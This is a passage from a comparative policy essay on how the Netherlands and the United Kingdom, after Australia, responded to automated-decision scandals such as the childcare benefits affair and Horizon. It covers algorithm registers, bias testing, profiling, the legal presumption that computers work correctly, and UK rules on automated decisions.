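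Attention to automated decisions has lasted. Three years after the royal commission reported, senators, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner were all working on them, and a central issue was how much power humans had over the result. Much of this interest comes from the aged-care dispute, so it may fall once the government settles that dispute.

Australia has no binding rule that gives humans authority over automated decisions. The Senate's bill and Chaney's bill are not law, and the disclosure duty of December 2026 does not require human authority. In home care, a binding rule contradicts the norm by forbidding assessors to change the automated result. Older people can ask for a review, but Robodebt's victims could too.

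New systems do little better. The government launched the home-care tool without the override that its developers had tested, and proposed to automate judgement in disability support. The A$44 million for welfare is a real cost borne for the sake of human decisions, but it came after a finding that the automated cancellations were unlawful, so fear of another Robodebt court case could explain it as well as a norm could. This sign is at best half met, and only in the agency with the worst history.

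Censure from people without a stake is the strongest evidence of the five. Anderson and the human rights commissioners gain nothing from a change in the rules. Anderson recommended an override without establishing how often the tool was wrong, so he objected to the absence of a human in itself, not only to the bad results. Criticism from elected politicians is weaker evidence, because opposition parties benefit when a government is embarrassed. No Labor member is among the prominent critics, and no one has played the role Pieter Omtzigt did in the Netherlands.

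No one in the government has been willing to argue publicly that the computer should have the last word. In their excuses, Rae said that the algorithm relied on assessors and Atkinson described the delegate as a check and balance. Both conceded that a human ought to be in charge and disputed whether one was missing. Pugh came closer to rejecting that standard when he complained about discretion, because he treated the human's freedom to depart from the formula as the original fault. But even he also said that assessors played "a critical role", and ministers have since promised a way round the algorithm for exceptional cases.

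## What the Netherlands changed

The Dutch argued mostly over whom a computer may single out for checking, because caseworkers in the childcare affair already decided every claim that the risk model selected. In Australia, the argument was over whether an official may change a computer's result. Since 2021, Dutch ministries, regulators and members of parliament have produced a public register of algorithms, an impact assessment, a testing standard, a discrimination test and several bills. Agencies are not legally required to use most of these.

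| Measure | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Court rulings of 2017 and 2018 | Binding | Agencies disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision |
| Data Processing by Partnerships Act | Binding | A person checks the results when agencies analyse pooled data |
| Algorithm Register | Voluntary | Agencies describe their algorithms in public |
| Human-rights impact assessment | Recommended | Agencies weigh the effect on rights |
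| Technical agreement NTA 8047 | Voluntary | Agencies test profiling algorithms for bias |
| Discrimination test | Voluntary | Agencies examine their own procedures |
| Bill on the General Administrative Law Act | Still a bill in August 2025 | Officials explain, hear and correct more |
| Law on honest mistakes | Announced in July 2025 | Agencies punish less and reclaim for a shorter period |
| Equal-treatment law for government | Draft expected in 2027 | People can complain of discrimination by any agency |

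### Money and enforcement

By May 2026 the government had spent more than €9 billion on compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026). An estimate from summer 2025 put the eventual bill at €14 billion (DutchNews.nl, *Van Hijum proposes law ending sanctions for “honest mistakes”*, 2025).

The data protection authority used powers it already had. It fined the tax authority in December 2021 for discriminatory processing of childcare claims, and again in April 2022 over its list of fraud suspects. In April 2024 it announced five years of closer supervision, which covers the risk models. In 2021 parliament asked the cabinet to stop using models that relied on people's origin, as well as indicators that stood in for origin. Government auditors concluded in 2024 that the ministries had searched their algorithms properly. These measures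 enforced the ban on discrimination and the rules on personal data, but did not settle how much officials must decide themselves.

### The register and its "human intervention" field

The Algorithm Register is a public website on which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Digital Government, the Dutch state's site on digital policy, counted more than 1,300 entries from over 500 bodies in April 2026. In July 2023 the government promised that the register would contain every high-risk algorithm of central government in 2025, and that year the ministries took stock and published what they found. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, two members of parliament, give this history in *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the memorandum to their bill, and complain that no law requires anyone to publish. The data protection authority also wants a legal duty to publish, according to PONT Data&Privacy's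 *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*.

Agencies also classify their own entries. By 26 March 2026 they had labelled 38 of 1,392 algorithms as high-risk AI, or less than 3 per cent, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination. The data protection authority thinks that agencies do not recognize such systems or do not understand the definition. The count is also low because the European definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a hand-made fraud profile can do a great deal of harm without counting as high-risk AI. Many municipal bodies have registered nothing. A large share of the entries cover office tasks such as processing e-mail, and one predicts when a paper container needs emptying.

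Each agency can state under the heading "Human intervention" what its staff do. The entry for the scheme that compensates the childcare parents, Algorithm Register's *KOT scheme*, shows that this field can leave the human role unclear. It describes software that helps to sort more than 70,000 applications. Under "Human intervention", the entry calls employees "central and indispensable" and states that an employee performs every case review and may depart from the algorithm's outcome. But according to the technical description, fixed criteria first divide the parents into those who were wronged, possibly wronged and probably not wronged. Only the last two groups then receive a manual assessment. Parents in the first group will probably qualify for €30,000, and the entry does not explain who, if anyone, looks at their cases. An employee may approve the payments without assessing them, or the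 field may describe a later stage.

A parent who receives €30,000 without anyone reviewing the case has little reason to complain. According to the entry, some parents were paid money they were not entitled to, and those who needed manual assessment could face long waits. In this scheme, human assessment therefore made some parents wait longer for redress.

Digital Government reports that the competition authority describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms, because full disclosure could undermine its supervision of companies. That reason is fair, but fraud investigators could also give it for withholding the profiles that matter most here.

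### Impact assessments and tests

Utrecht University developed the Impact Assessment of Human Rights and Algorithms for the home affairs ministry, to get officials to discuss human rights when they use an algorithm. The February 2026 version takes account of practical experience and the EU's AI Act, according to Digital Government. Government guidelines stress the importance of such assessments. They work on a "comply or explain" basis, so agencies follow the guidelines or explain why they don't.

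*Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, cites a 2024 finding by the national Court of Audit that agencies had made no impact assessment for most of the AI systems they reported, including a third of the high-risk ones. It adds that the Council of State has hinted that an agency without an assessment may be worse off when it defends an automated decision in court. The Council's judicial division is the country's highest administrative court, so this hint may do more than the guidelines have to get agencies to make assessments.

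In July 2026 a technical agreement, NTA 8047, set out practical steps for managing bias in profiling algorithms. Public agencies, companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the work, guided by the national standards institute. Proxies, which are characteristics that stand in for ones the law protects, are the hardest thing to test for. Toeslagen's model used nationality directly, but a model can reach much the same result through proxies.

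Suppose an agency checks student grants by postcode alone. In one district, 600 of 1,000 students have a migration background, and in another 100 of 1,000 do. The agency checks 100 students in the first district and 20 in the second, picking them at random within each. On average it will check 62 of the 700 students with a migration background and 58 of the other 1,300:

62 ÷ 700 = 8.9 per cent

58 ÷ 1,300 = 4.5 per cent

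A student with a migration background is about twice as likely to be checked, although the software has no record of anyone's origin. Testers can't measure this difference without knowing the students' backgrounds, which is sensitive data that an agency may not hold. The ministry is examining how agencies could use such data for these tests, and whether they could all use a tool built by the government's economic forecasting bureau. It promised parliament a progress report in early 2027.

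Even a correct calculation does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the law allows some indirect distinctions if they are necessary and proportionate. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in March 2026 that quantitative methods were not enough on their own.

The bill by Six Dijkstra and Kathmann would require qualitative and quantitative tests of profiling algorithms. Agencies would have to publish the results in the register and mention them in letters to the people concerned. The bill is also one of the few Dutch proposals since the affair to include safeguards meant to make human involvement in profiling "meaningful", a term the data protection authority tried to define in guidance in July 2025.

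### The call to stop profiling

The Netherlands set up the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the state commission whose report counted the register's entries, in 2022, partly because of the childcare affair. On 7 May 2026 the commission went beyond tests and called on the government to halt its current data-driven profiling and limit any further spread. It said agencies should check people at random or check everyone.

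Its report argues that profiles are built from old records, which contain the results of selective checks, so the groups that officials have checked most will look the riskiest. Several agencies may then single out the same people, who seldom know about it. The agencies seldom show that profiling works better than chance.

The argument gained support in 2023, two years after the cabinet resigned, when journalists found that the student finance agency DUO had aimed its fraud checks mostly at students with a migration background. The checks covered grants for students who live away from home. According to the commission, DUO had not looked hard enough at alternatives to its algorithm. The cabinet apologized and the state repaid the fines, setting aside €61 million.

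Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, who want to keep profiling but regulate it, argue that it can make social provision more effective and affordable. If 2 per cent of students claim wrongly and DUO has the staff for 1,000 checks, random selection will find about 20 of these students, and a profile that is three times as good will find about 60. But DUO could know that its profile was three times as good only by running some random checks for comparison, so even a minister who rejects the commission's advice has a reason to run them. The commission also raises the theoretical possibility that people outside the profile will cheat more if they expect no check.

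The government has not adopted the proposal. On 10 June, member of parliament Beckerman asked it to carry out the commission's recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In a letter of 2 July, the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that he was still studying the commission's final report and could not yet give a date for the cabinet's answer, which would also cover profiling (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). Meanwhile, DUO is building a new system to detect misuse of the grant. The education minister has promised an independent check before it starts (Punt., *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude, adviseert staatscommissie*, 2026).

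Heerma had already refused the commission on a smaller matter when he kept its discrimination test voluntary in May 2026. In the test, a public body's staff hold four group sessions to look for points where their procedures could treat people unfairly because of their background. Parliament had passed a motion that all public service providers should use the test, but Heerma argued that it was too new, that compulsion could weaken its effect, and that some organizations had their own equivalents. His ministry will spend more than €4.3 million by 2030 to encourage its use.

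The bodies with the most to find are probably not the first to volunteer for the test, though making it compulsory could turn an honest conversation into paperwork. About 40 bodies had taken the test in the previous six months, while more than 500 had put an algorithm in the register. Heerma himself had co-sponsored the motion that led to the commission, according to Gemeente.nu's *Staatscommissie wil einde aan profileren van burgers met data*. In its final report, the commission complained that the government had not done enough with its earlier recommendations, according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026).

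### Why an algorithm is hard to take to court

Dutch administrative courts hear appeals against a "decision", which the General Administrative Law Act defines as a written decision by a public authority that contains a legal act under public law. A letter that cuts a parent's benefit qualifies because it changes what the state owes her, but an agency's choice to use a risk model does not, nor does its use of the model. Agencies need no special permission to use algorithms in support of their work unless a law requires it, so there is often also no licence or approval to contest.

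An administrative judge hearing an appeal against a single decision may examine the regulation or policy rule it is based on, but only as part of that appeal. Challenges to the system itself must go to the civil courts, where an organization usually sues on behalf of many people. In one such case, in February 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. SyRI was a government system that pooled data on work, tax and benefits to flag possible fraudsters, and public bodies used it in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. The ruling came ten months before the first parliamentary report on the childcare affair, so the affair cannot explain it.

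The distinction does the most damage in risk selection. Suppose a model selects a student for inspection three times, and each time the inspector finds everything in order. She may have suffered discrimination, but the agency has made no decision about her grant that she could appeal. A student who loses her grant can appeal, but she may not know that a profile prompted the inspection.

Case law gives some help to people who do have a decision to contest. In two rulings of 2017 and 2018 on AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution, the Council of State required authorities to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision, in full and without being asked. Verboeket and van den Brink trace this duty to the old principles that authorities must take care and give reasons. The duty is among the strongest rules the Dutch have, and it also predates the scandal.

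The Institute for Human Rights is cheaper to use than the courts, but the equal-treatment law lets it judge government action only in limited fields. One of these is race discrimination in social security, which allowed it to hear dozens of cases from childcare parents. The government has begun work on a bill to extend the law to government action more widely, and Heerma expects a draft for consultation in the first half of 2027. Carolus Grütters proposed a more direct remedy to the state commission. He would define a "selection decision" in the General Administrative Law Act, which would give the student with three visits a decision to contest. He would also require random samples unless an agency proves that they are impossible and that its own selection does not discriminate.

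### The bills against harshness

The parliamentary reports of 2020 and 2024 found the law itself too harsh. Two proposals respond to that finding, and neither is mainly about computers.

In July 2025 Eddy van Hijum, then social affairs minister, announced a law that would end automatic penalties for honest mistakes. It would let benefit agencies issue a warning in more cases before imposing a sanction, and cut the time limit for reclaiming overpaid benefits from 20 years to five.

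The other proposal amends the General Administrative Law Act, which governs nearly every dealing between a citizen and the state. The government had also consulted on specific rules for algorithms, but in July 2025 it announced more research first. PONT Data&Privacy's *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb* (2025), a commentary written the following month, therefore examines what the general bill would do for people who face an automated decision:

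- An official could depart from a statute if the result would be out of proportion to its purpose.
- Agencies would have to hear people before taking an unexpected financial decision that would seriously reduce their spending power. At present many such decisions are exempt.
- Each decision would name a contact, and after a fully automated decision this would have to be a knowledgeable official with access to the file.
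- Agencies would have to give reasons that the reader can understand, and could correct obvious errors more easily.

The power to depart from a statute would serve the same purpose as the hardship clause that the cabinet had refused for childcare benefit. A parent who had paid most of her share would have had a legal argument against repaying everything, and the official would have had the authority to accept it. For automated decisions, though, the explanatory memorandum requires an agency to weigh only the special circumstances it knows about, and software has only the information in its fields. In most cases a human would review the circumstances only if the person affected raised them in an objection, so the burden would stay on that person, as before.

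These bills would bring more human judgement into official decisions than the register or the tests do. Both were still proposals in the summer of 2025, more than four years after the cabinet resigned.

### Did the reforms aim at the wrong thing?

OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, an essay written before most of these measures took shape, argues that a campaign directed only at algorithms will fail. It says the root cause is a political climate that treats poor people and immigrants as suspects. The same parties formed the next cabinet, and a bill then before parliament, which opponents called "Super-SyRI", would let public bodies and companies pool even more data than SyRI had.

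Parliament later passed that bill as the Data Processing by Partnerships Act. The data protection authority had wanted a judge to review such profiling, but under the act the government checks itself. DUO's algorithm and the slow progress of the bills against harshness also support the essay's view. Those bills come closest to changing the policy the essay criticizes.

Defenders of the reforms can answer that agencies now have to justify practices they once did not have to explain. According to Digital Government, the home affairs ministry and the city of Amsterdam both regard registration as "just the starting point" for a debate about safeguards, including whether to stop using a system. The partnerships act also contains safeguards, each of which SyRI's critics would have welcomed. A person must check whether the result of an automated analysis was produced carefully, the partners must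 explain their indicators to the public, and they may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace.

The reply holds for the partnerships and for agencies that have to defend a decision in court. For other agencies, "have to" is too strong, because they face no penalty merely for registering and assessing nothing. The register has still made the gap visible, since without it the state commission could not have shown that agencies rate fewer than 3 per cent of their published algorithms as high-risk.

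### The Netherlands on the five signs

Attention has lasted longer in the Netherlands than in Australia. More than five years after the cabinet fell, ministers, regulators and parliament were still arguing over profiling, and in October 2026 government auditors reported on how agencies use the register. Most of the argument is about discrimination and secrecy, and human authority is a side issue.

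The Netherlands has a binding rule on human involvement, but it is narrow. The partnerships act requires a person to be involved only when bodies analyse data together, and that person has to check how the result came about but not to decide what should happen to anyone. Outside such partnerships, European data protection law limits fully automated decisions, but Dutch law exempts those that involve no profiling if the agency takes suitable measures to protect people's rights. A Dutch version of Robodebt that applied one formula to everyone might therefore be exempt, although the duties of care and disclosure would still apply.

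New systems have a mixed record. The compensation scheme sends doubtful cases to staff, even though this means long waits, but the agency that caused the scandal runs it, as happened with the repairs to Australian welfare. Random checks would be the clearest example of an agency accepting worse results to meet the standard, since it would find fewer wrongful claims. No minister has ordered them, and DUO's new system will only undergo an outside check before it starts.

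As in Australia, the strongest sign of a norm is censure from people without a stake. The data protection authority, the Institute for Human Rights and the state commission all criticize systems in general, before anyone has proved harm in a particular case. They mostly object to unequal selection, and having a person review each selected case would not satisfy them.

Officials who defend their systems concede that humans should decide. The register has a place for every agency to describe the human role, and the compensation scheme's entry describes its employees as indispensable. But many Dutch authorities that used algorithms already took this position before the childcare affair became a national scandal. In a 2018 survey, they stressed that a civil servant reviewed or investigated each outcome before anyone made a decision.

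## What the United Kingdom changed

The Horizon scandal drew the most public attention of the three, and the response dealt mainly with past harm. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions, and the government paid compensation. Lawyers and peers then argued over how far courts should trust a computer's figures, but there was no known change in the law by December 2026. Parliament meanwhile loosened the limits on fully automated decisions in a separate Act.

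### How courts came to presume that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 let criminal courts in England and Wales accept a statement in a computer-produced document only if the party using it, including the prosecution, could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the statement inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that its faults had not affected the document's accuracy. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the text.

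The test was easier to pass than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case that depended on till rolls, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills and the computer connected to them had been working. Any witness who knew the system could give this evidence, so the prosecution did not need an expert.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on section 69 in 1995 and two years later recommended repealing it without a replacement. In its view, the section missed the most common cause of error, people entering the wrong data. Because computers were networked, the person holding a printout also often could not testify about the machine that had produced it. The commission expected the courts to fall back on an older common-law rule. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the rule: without evidence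 to the contrary, a court presumes that "mechanical instruments" were in order at the time. Judges had applied it to devices such as traffic lights and speedometers, and the commission made clear that it covered computers too. Horizon's faults, however, were not visible in the way a broken traffic light's usually are.

In the consultation, the Post Office complained that the existing rule was too strict and could hamper prosecutions, and it supported a presumption that the machine was working. That presumption later protected the Post Office's own figures from challenge, but the submission is not evidence of a plan to hide Horizon's faults, because the system was not yet in general use. Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches.

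### What a defendant has to show

The presumption of computer reliability is rebuttable. The prosecution first puts the computer's figure in evidence without offering evidence that the computer was working correctly. If the defendant then shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was.

The "may not" test is harder to meet than it sounds, because the evidence needed consists of error logs, bug reports and records of remote access, all of which belong to whoever runs the system. This is the central objection to the rule in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*. A defendant who asks for the logs has to explain why they are relevant, which is hard to do without having seen them. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, told the Ministry of Justice that Horizon defendants had struggled to get such records and that some lower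 courts lacked the expertise to examine complex software. Seema Misra failed even though she had a lawyer and an expert witness.

The presumption also affected people who never went to trial. If a subpostmaster's lawyer expected the court to trust the computer evidence, the subpostmaster had good reason to accept a plea bargain like Jo Hamilton's.

The repeal of section 69 does not explain everything. The Post Office also broke its duty to disclose material that might help the defence. Subpostmasters suffered before the repeal too. In the 1990s some branches used Capture, an accounting program that ran on a single computer from floppy disks, and campaigners say that its errors led to wrongful prosecutions. Section 69 was still in force for those that took place before April 2000.

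### Convictions quashed in bulk

After the television drama of January 2024, the government decided that the courts, which had overturned about a hundred convictions in three years, were too slow. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024, two days after the prime minister called an election and on the last day Parliament sat before the election.

The Act quashed every conviction that met its conditions, without an application or a hearing. The charge had to be for theft, fraud, false accounting or a similar offence, allegedly committed between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018. The accused had to have been running or working in a post office that used Horizon, and the charge had to relate to that work. The Act covered cases brought by the Post Office and the public prosecutors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It left out people whose appeals the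 Court of Appeal had already considered. Scotland passed its own Act a few weeks later.

Some lawyers objected that Parliament was overruling the courts. Ministers accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people, but judged this a smaller wrong than leaving innocent people convicted until they died. The Act therefore cleared people by a fixed rule, without a review of each case. Individual judgement had produced the convictions. Reviewing every file would also have taken years, and many files no longer existed. The Dutch recovery agency similarly used fixed criteria to identify parents whom the state had wronged.

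People whom the Act cleared had to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence before they could accept £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. By June 2025, the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 people across all the Horizon schemes.

The Act did not cover every subpostmaster's conviction. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 campaigners complained that the department was slow to review those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The government agreed to compensate people whom Capture had harmed, but their convictions, probably fewer than 30, had to go through the ordinary appeal route. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for subpostmasters for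 over 15 years, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first of these appeals. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

### The 2025 call for evidence

Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, opened the call for evidence on the presumption on 21 January 2025, and it closed on 15 April. In the government's press release, she warned against a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The government asked whether the presumption was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, what other countries did and what should replace it.

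The ministry already had answers to some of these questions. It had asked a group of lawyers and computer scientists for recommendations, which IALS published in 2020. The group proposed that anyone relying on a computer's output should first disclose basic records, such as the log of known errors. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had a worked-out solution more than three years before the drama opened the policy window. When the call appeared, one peer described it as "a backward step" in a Lords debate, according to the parliamentary record republished by Parallel Parliament.

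The ministry proposed that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

| Covered by a reform | Left out |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, e-mails and social media posts |
| Automated fraud or plagiarism detection | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports from records that staff enter on devices, such as hospital handsets | Breathalyser readouts and reports extracted from mobile phones |

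The boundary exists so that courts don't waste time on proof that a phone stored a threatening message correctly. But the examples don't follow the principle. A breathalyser calculates a result from a sensor reading, so its software clearly generates evidence, yet the ministry left it out, presumably because the courts handle so many drink-driving cases.

Horizon is a harder case because it both recorded what staff entered and calculated the balance. At Dalmellington, the screen froze and Horizon recorded one delivery as four, then calculated the balance correctly from that wrong record. A rule for generated evidence would help only if it also covered the records the software worked from. The response from PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, similarly distinguished the direct output of a computer process from a recording of human action. According to the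 project's summary, the response proposed putting the burden on the prosecution and applying three tiers of scrutiny, with the closest for AI systems that produce probabilities.

### Who should have to prove what

Reformers tried to change the law in two data bills and then in the Victims and Courts Bill. Their February 2026 amendment to that bill would have restored section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the case for it made by Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the campaign group Liberty. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof, and that a lone defendant could not examine the workings of a company's computer system. Lord Arbuthnot, Lord Beamish and Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on technology, signed the amendment. In its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), the law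 reform charity JUSTICE supported it and added AI and deepfakes to the reasons for acting.

Conservative and Labour ministers have given much the same reply since 2024. *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records Kidron reading two examples to the House. In April 2024 a Conservative minister said that almost all criminal cases relied on computer evidence, so a change could impede prosecutors. In December that year his Labour successor warned of unnecessary delays. Kidron argued that if computer evidence is so common, exempting it from proof matters even more.

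Baroness Levitt, the justice minister and a former judge and prosecutor, gave the fullest version of the government's case in February 2026. Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records her accepting that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she argued that section 69 dated from a time when few documents came from computers. Today it would apply to text messages, medical records, driver-licensing printouts and the police's own records of previous convictions, and she feared it could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill". She was more open to a rule for convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.

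*‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’*, an article by the law firm EMM Legal, suggested that reform could bring one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' duties in a generation. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, who wants a new regulatory system for computers, concedes that the presumption speeds up litigation.

The delay argument is strong against section 69 as Parliament wrote it in 1984, but weaker against later proposals. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reprints one such proposal, a clause that Arbuthnot and others drafted. It would admit electronic evidence if nobody challenges it, if the court is satisfied that nobody could reasonably challenge the system, or if the court is satisfied that the system is reliable. Most text messages would be admitted because nobody would challenge them. The amount of delay would depend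 on how many defendants challenged good evidence to gain time, and nobody has estimated that number.

The clause would leave a great deal to judges. Beamish described a Capture case in which June Tooby, a postmistress from County Durham, defended herself and told the judge why she thought the computer was wrong. The judge dismissed her argument out of hand. Such a judge might well be satisfied that nobody could reasonably challenge the system. The same doubt applies to section 69, since the Fujitsu engineer who vouched for Horizon at Misra's trial could presumably have signed the certificate. Early disclosure of error logs looks the most useful of the proposals, because a defendant could use them whatever the court presumed.

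### Where reform stood in December 2026

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in February after Levitt indicated that she was looking for a way forward. When the bill returned on 10 March, the government offered to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how the courts manage criminal cases. Arbuthnot thanked the minister but said that the plan left the absurdity in place, and Kidron called it a "quick fix", according to Parallel Parliament. Such rules can make parties raise disputes early and exchange documents, which might help defendants, but they do not remove the presumption. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

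The ministry had promised to publish a summary of the responses to its call for evidence. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as a closed call for evidence, a label that normally changes once a response is published. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* had earlier reported that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

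Keir Starmer's government left office in 2026, and its successor kept Sackman at the justice ministry. The new government's first announcements on the courts, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) and *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), both from October, promised faster justice and fewer delays. Neither government is known to have announced a decision on the presumption. When asked in February why there was no answer after nine months, Levitt had blamed a lack of "bandwidth".

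The government moved faster on software for the police. In July 2026 it accepted a recommendation to legislate so that officers can use AI to review evidence, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The software would sort and summarize the millions of files that officers search for material they must disclose. There is a good reason for this, since officers spend hundreds of thousands of hours a year on files for cases that prosecutors then drop. But if the software misses a document that would help the defence, the defendant, like the subpostmasters, will have no way of knowing that it exists.

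### A looser rule on automated decisions

Britain had a general rule on automated decisions in Article 22 of the data protection regulation it inherited from the European Union. The article gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions were decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

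Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and section 80 came into force on 5 February 2026.

| Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ordinary data, such as income | Forbidden, with the three exceptions | Allowed on almost any lawful ground for using data |
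| Uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Allowed only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest | Much the same |
| What the person can ask for afterwards | To have a human intervene, to give a view and to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The old article did not define "solely". The new definition is an improvement, because an official who signs whatever appears on the screen should not count as meaningful involvement. But Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so a later government could lower the standard with the approval of both Houses but without a new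 Act.

Under the new rule, the department could fully automate a British Robodebt because it would use income data. It would still have to provide for human review by telling people about the decision, hearing their objections, providing a human on request and letting them contest the result. The old rule might not have prevented the scheme either, because it allowed automation that the law authorized, and the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. A British version of Australia's home-care tool would face stricter limits because it would use health data. The dispute would be over whether an assessor who cannot change the result is meaningfully involved.

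The Act places one stronger duty on the police and other law enforcement bodies. They may withhold the usual safeguards when, for example, telling the person affected would prejudice an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. In all other cases, the person affected has to start the review.

Neither rule applies when software flags a case as risky and an official then decides it. The Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to pick out claims for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. Its own analysis, released in 2024 under freedom of information law, found that the model selected people at different rates depending on their age, nationality and other characteristics. The department responded that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

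The loosening of Article 22 had nothing to do with Horizon. The government had consulted on abolishing the article in 2021, and a Conservative bill with similar provisions to the 2025 Act was already before Parliament when the drama aired. That bill lapsed at the 2024 election, and Labour revived the idea. Reformers tried to add their clause on computer evidence to Labour's version, but ministers refused it while widening what public bodies could automate.

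### A register and a private member's bill

Central departments also have to describe their algorithms in public. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template introduced in 2021, covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Like the Dutch register, it includes a field for the human role. The government made the standard mandatory for departments in February 2024, but by policy, not law. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. That is a small fraction of the Dutch register's total, though that register also covers municipalities.

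Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill in September 2024 to give such duties legal force. It would have required public bodies to assess the effects of a system before using it, publish a record of it and give people access to an independent service for disputes. The Lords debated the bill that December. It never reached the Commons and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026.

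### Why the scandal did not produce a rule on who decides

People already made the decisions in the Horizon cases, so campaigners had better reason to ask whether the Post Office should have been able to prosecute at all than to ask for human review. A Commons committee recommended safeguards for private prosecutions in 2020. The Victims and Courts Act lets the government set the rates at which private prosecutors recover their costs from public funds, but Levitt assured the Lords that the right to prosecute privately would remain.

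The victims sought redress, which ministers could provide by passing one short Act and spending money. Both main parties could support this because it did not require any department to work differently. A change in the presumption would have affected police forces and prosecutors in nearly every case, and a stricter rule on automated decisions would have gone against a policy of both parties, which saw automation as a source of growth and savings. This is Downs's cycle with unusually high spending in the middle stage, since the government paid well over a billion pounds for past harm but balked at the burden of the rule meant to prevent more.

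The dispute over the presumption that computers work correctly concerns human authority in one respect. Jurors and magistrates can disbelieve a computer, but they seldom have grounds to do so unless someone is required to produce them. Reformers were trying to give the people who already had authority the means to doubt the machine, which might have helped Misra more than adding another official.

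### Britain and the five signs

Condemnation from people without a stake is stronger in Britain than in Australia or the Netherlands. Beamish and Chakrabarti are Labour peers who attacked a Labour government, and BCS and JUSTICE had nothing to gain from the outcome. They condemn unquestioning trust in a computer, a position close to the norm of human authority, but one that would not by itself require a human to make any decision. Peers were still pressing the government more than two years after the drama, and the inquiry's volumes on causes will probably revive interest when they appear.

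Unlike Australia, Britain has a binding rule on human authority over automated decisions, but it predates the peak of the Horizon scandal and Parliament has since weakened it. For ordinary data, the rule guarantees only human review, and only to people who ask for it. There is little evidence on new systems. No department is known to have accepted higher costs or slower decisions because of Horizon, and the plans for police disclosure are based on saving officers' time.

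Ministers defend themselves as if they accept the norm of human authority but find it inconvenient. None of those quoted in the Lords argued that courts should trust computers. Levitt acknowledged the injustice but cited the courts' workload. The interim director of the centre developing AI for the police spoke of professional judgement "that technology can never replace", and the benefits department pointed to its caseworkers.

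## Whether the demand spread to other countries

None of the three governments responded to its scandal with a general rule that a human must make official decisions or be able to change them, so other countries had no new law to copy. Politicians and campaigners abroad could still draw lessons from the scandals. If a law-maker there named one of the cases as a reason for acting, that is evidence that they did. A rule that predates a scandal's exposure cannot have been a response to it.

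### The rule is older than the scandals

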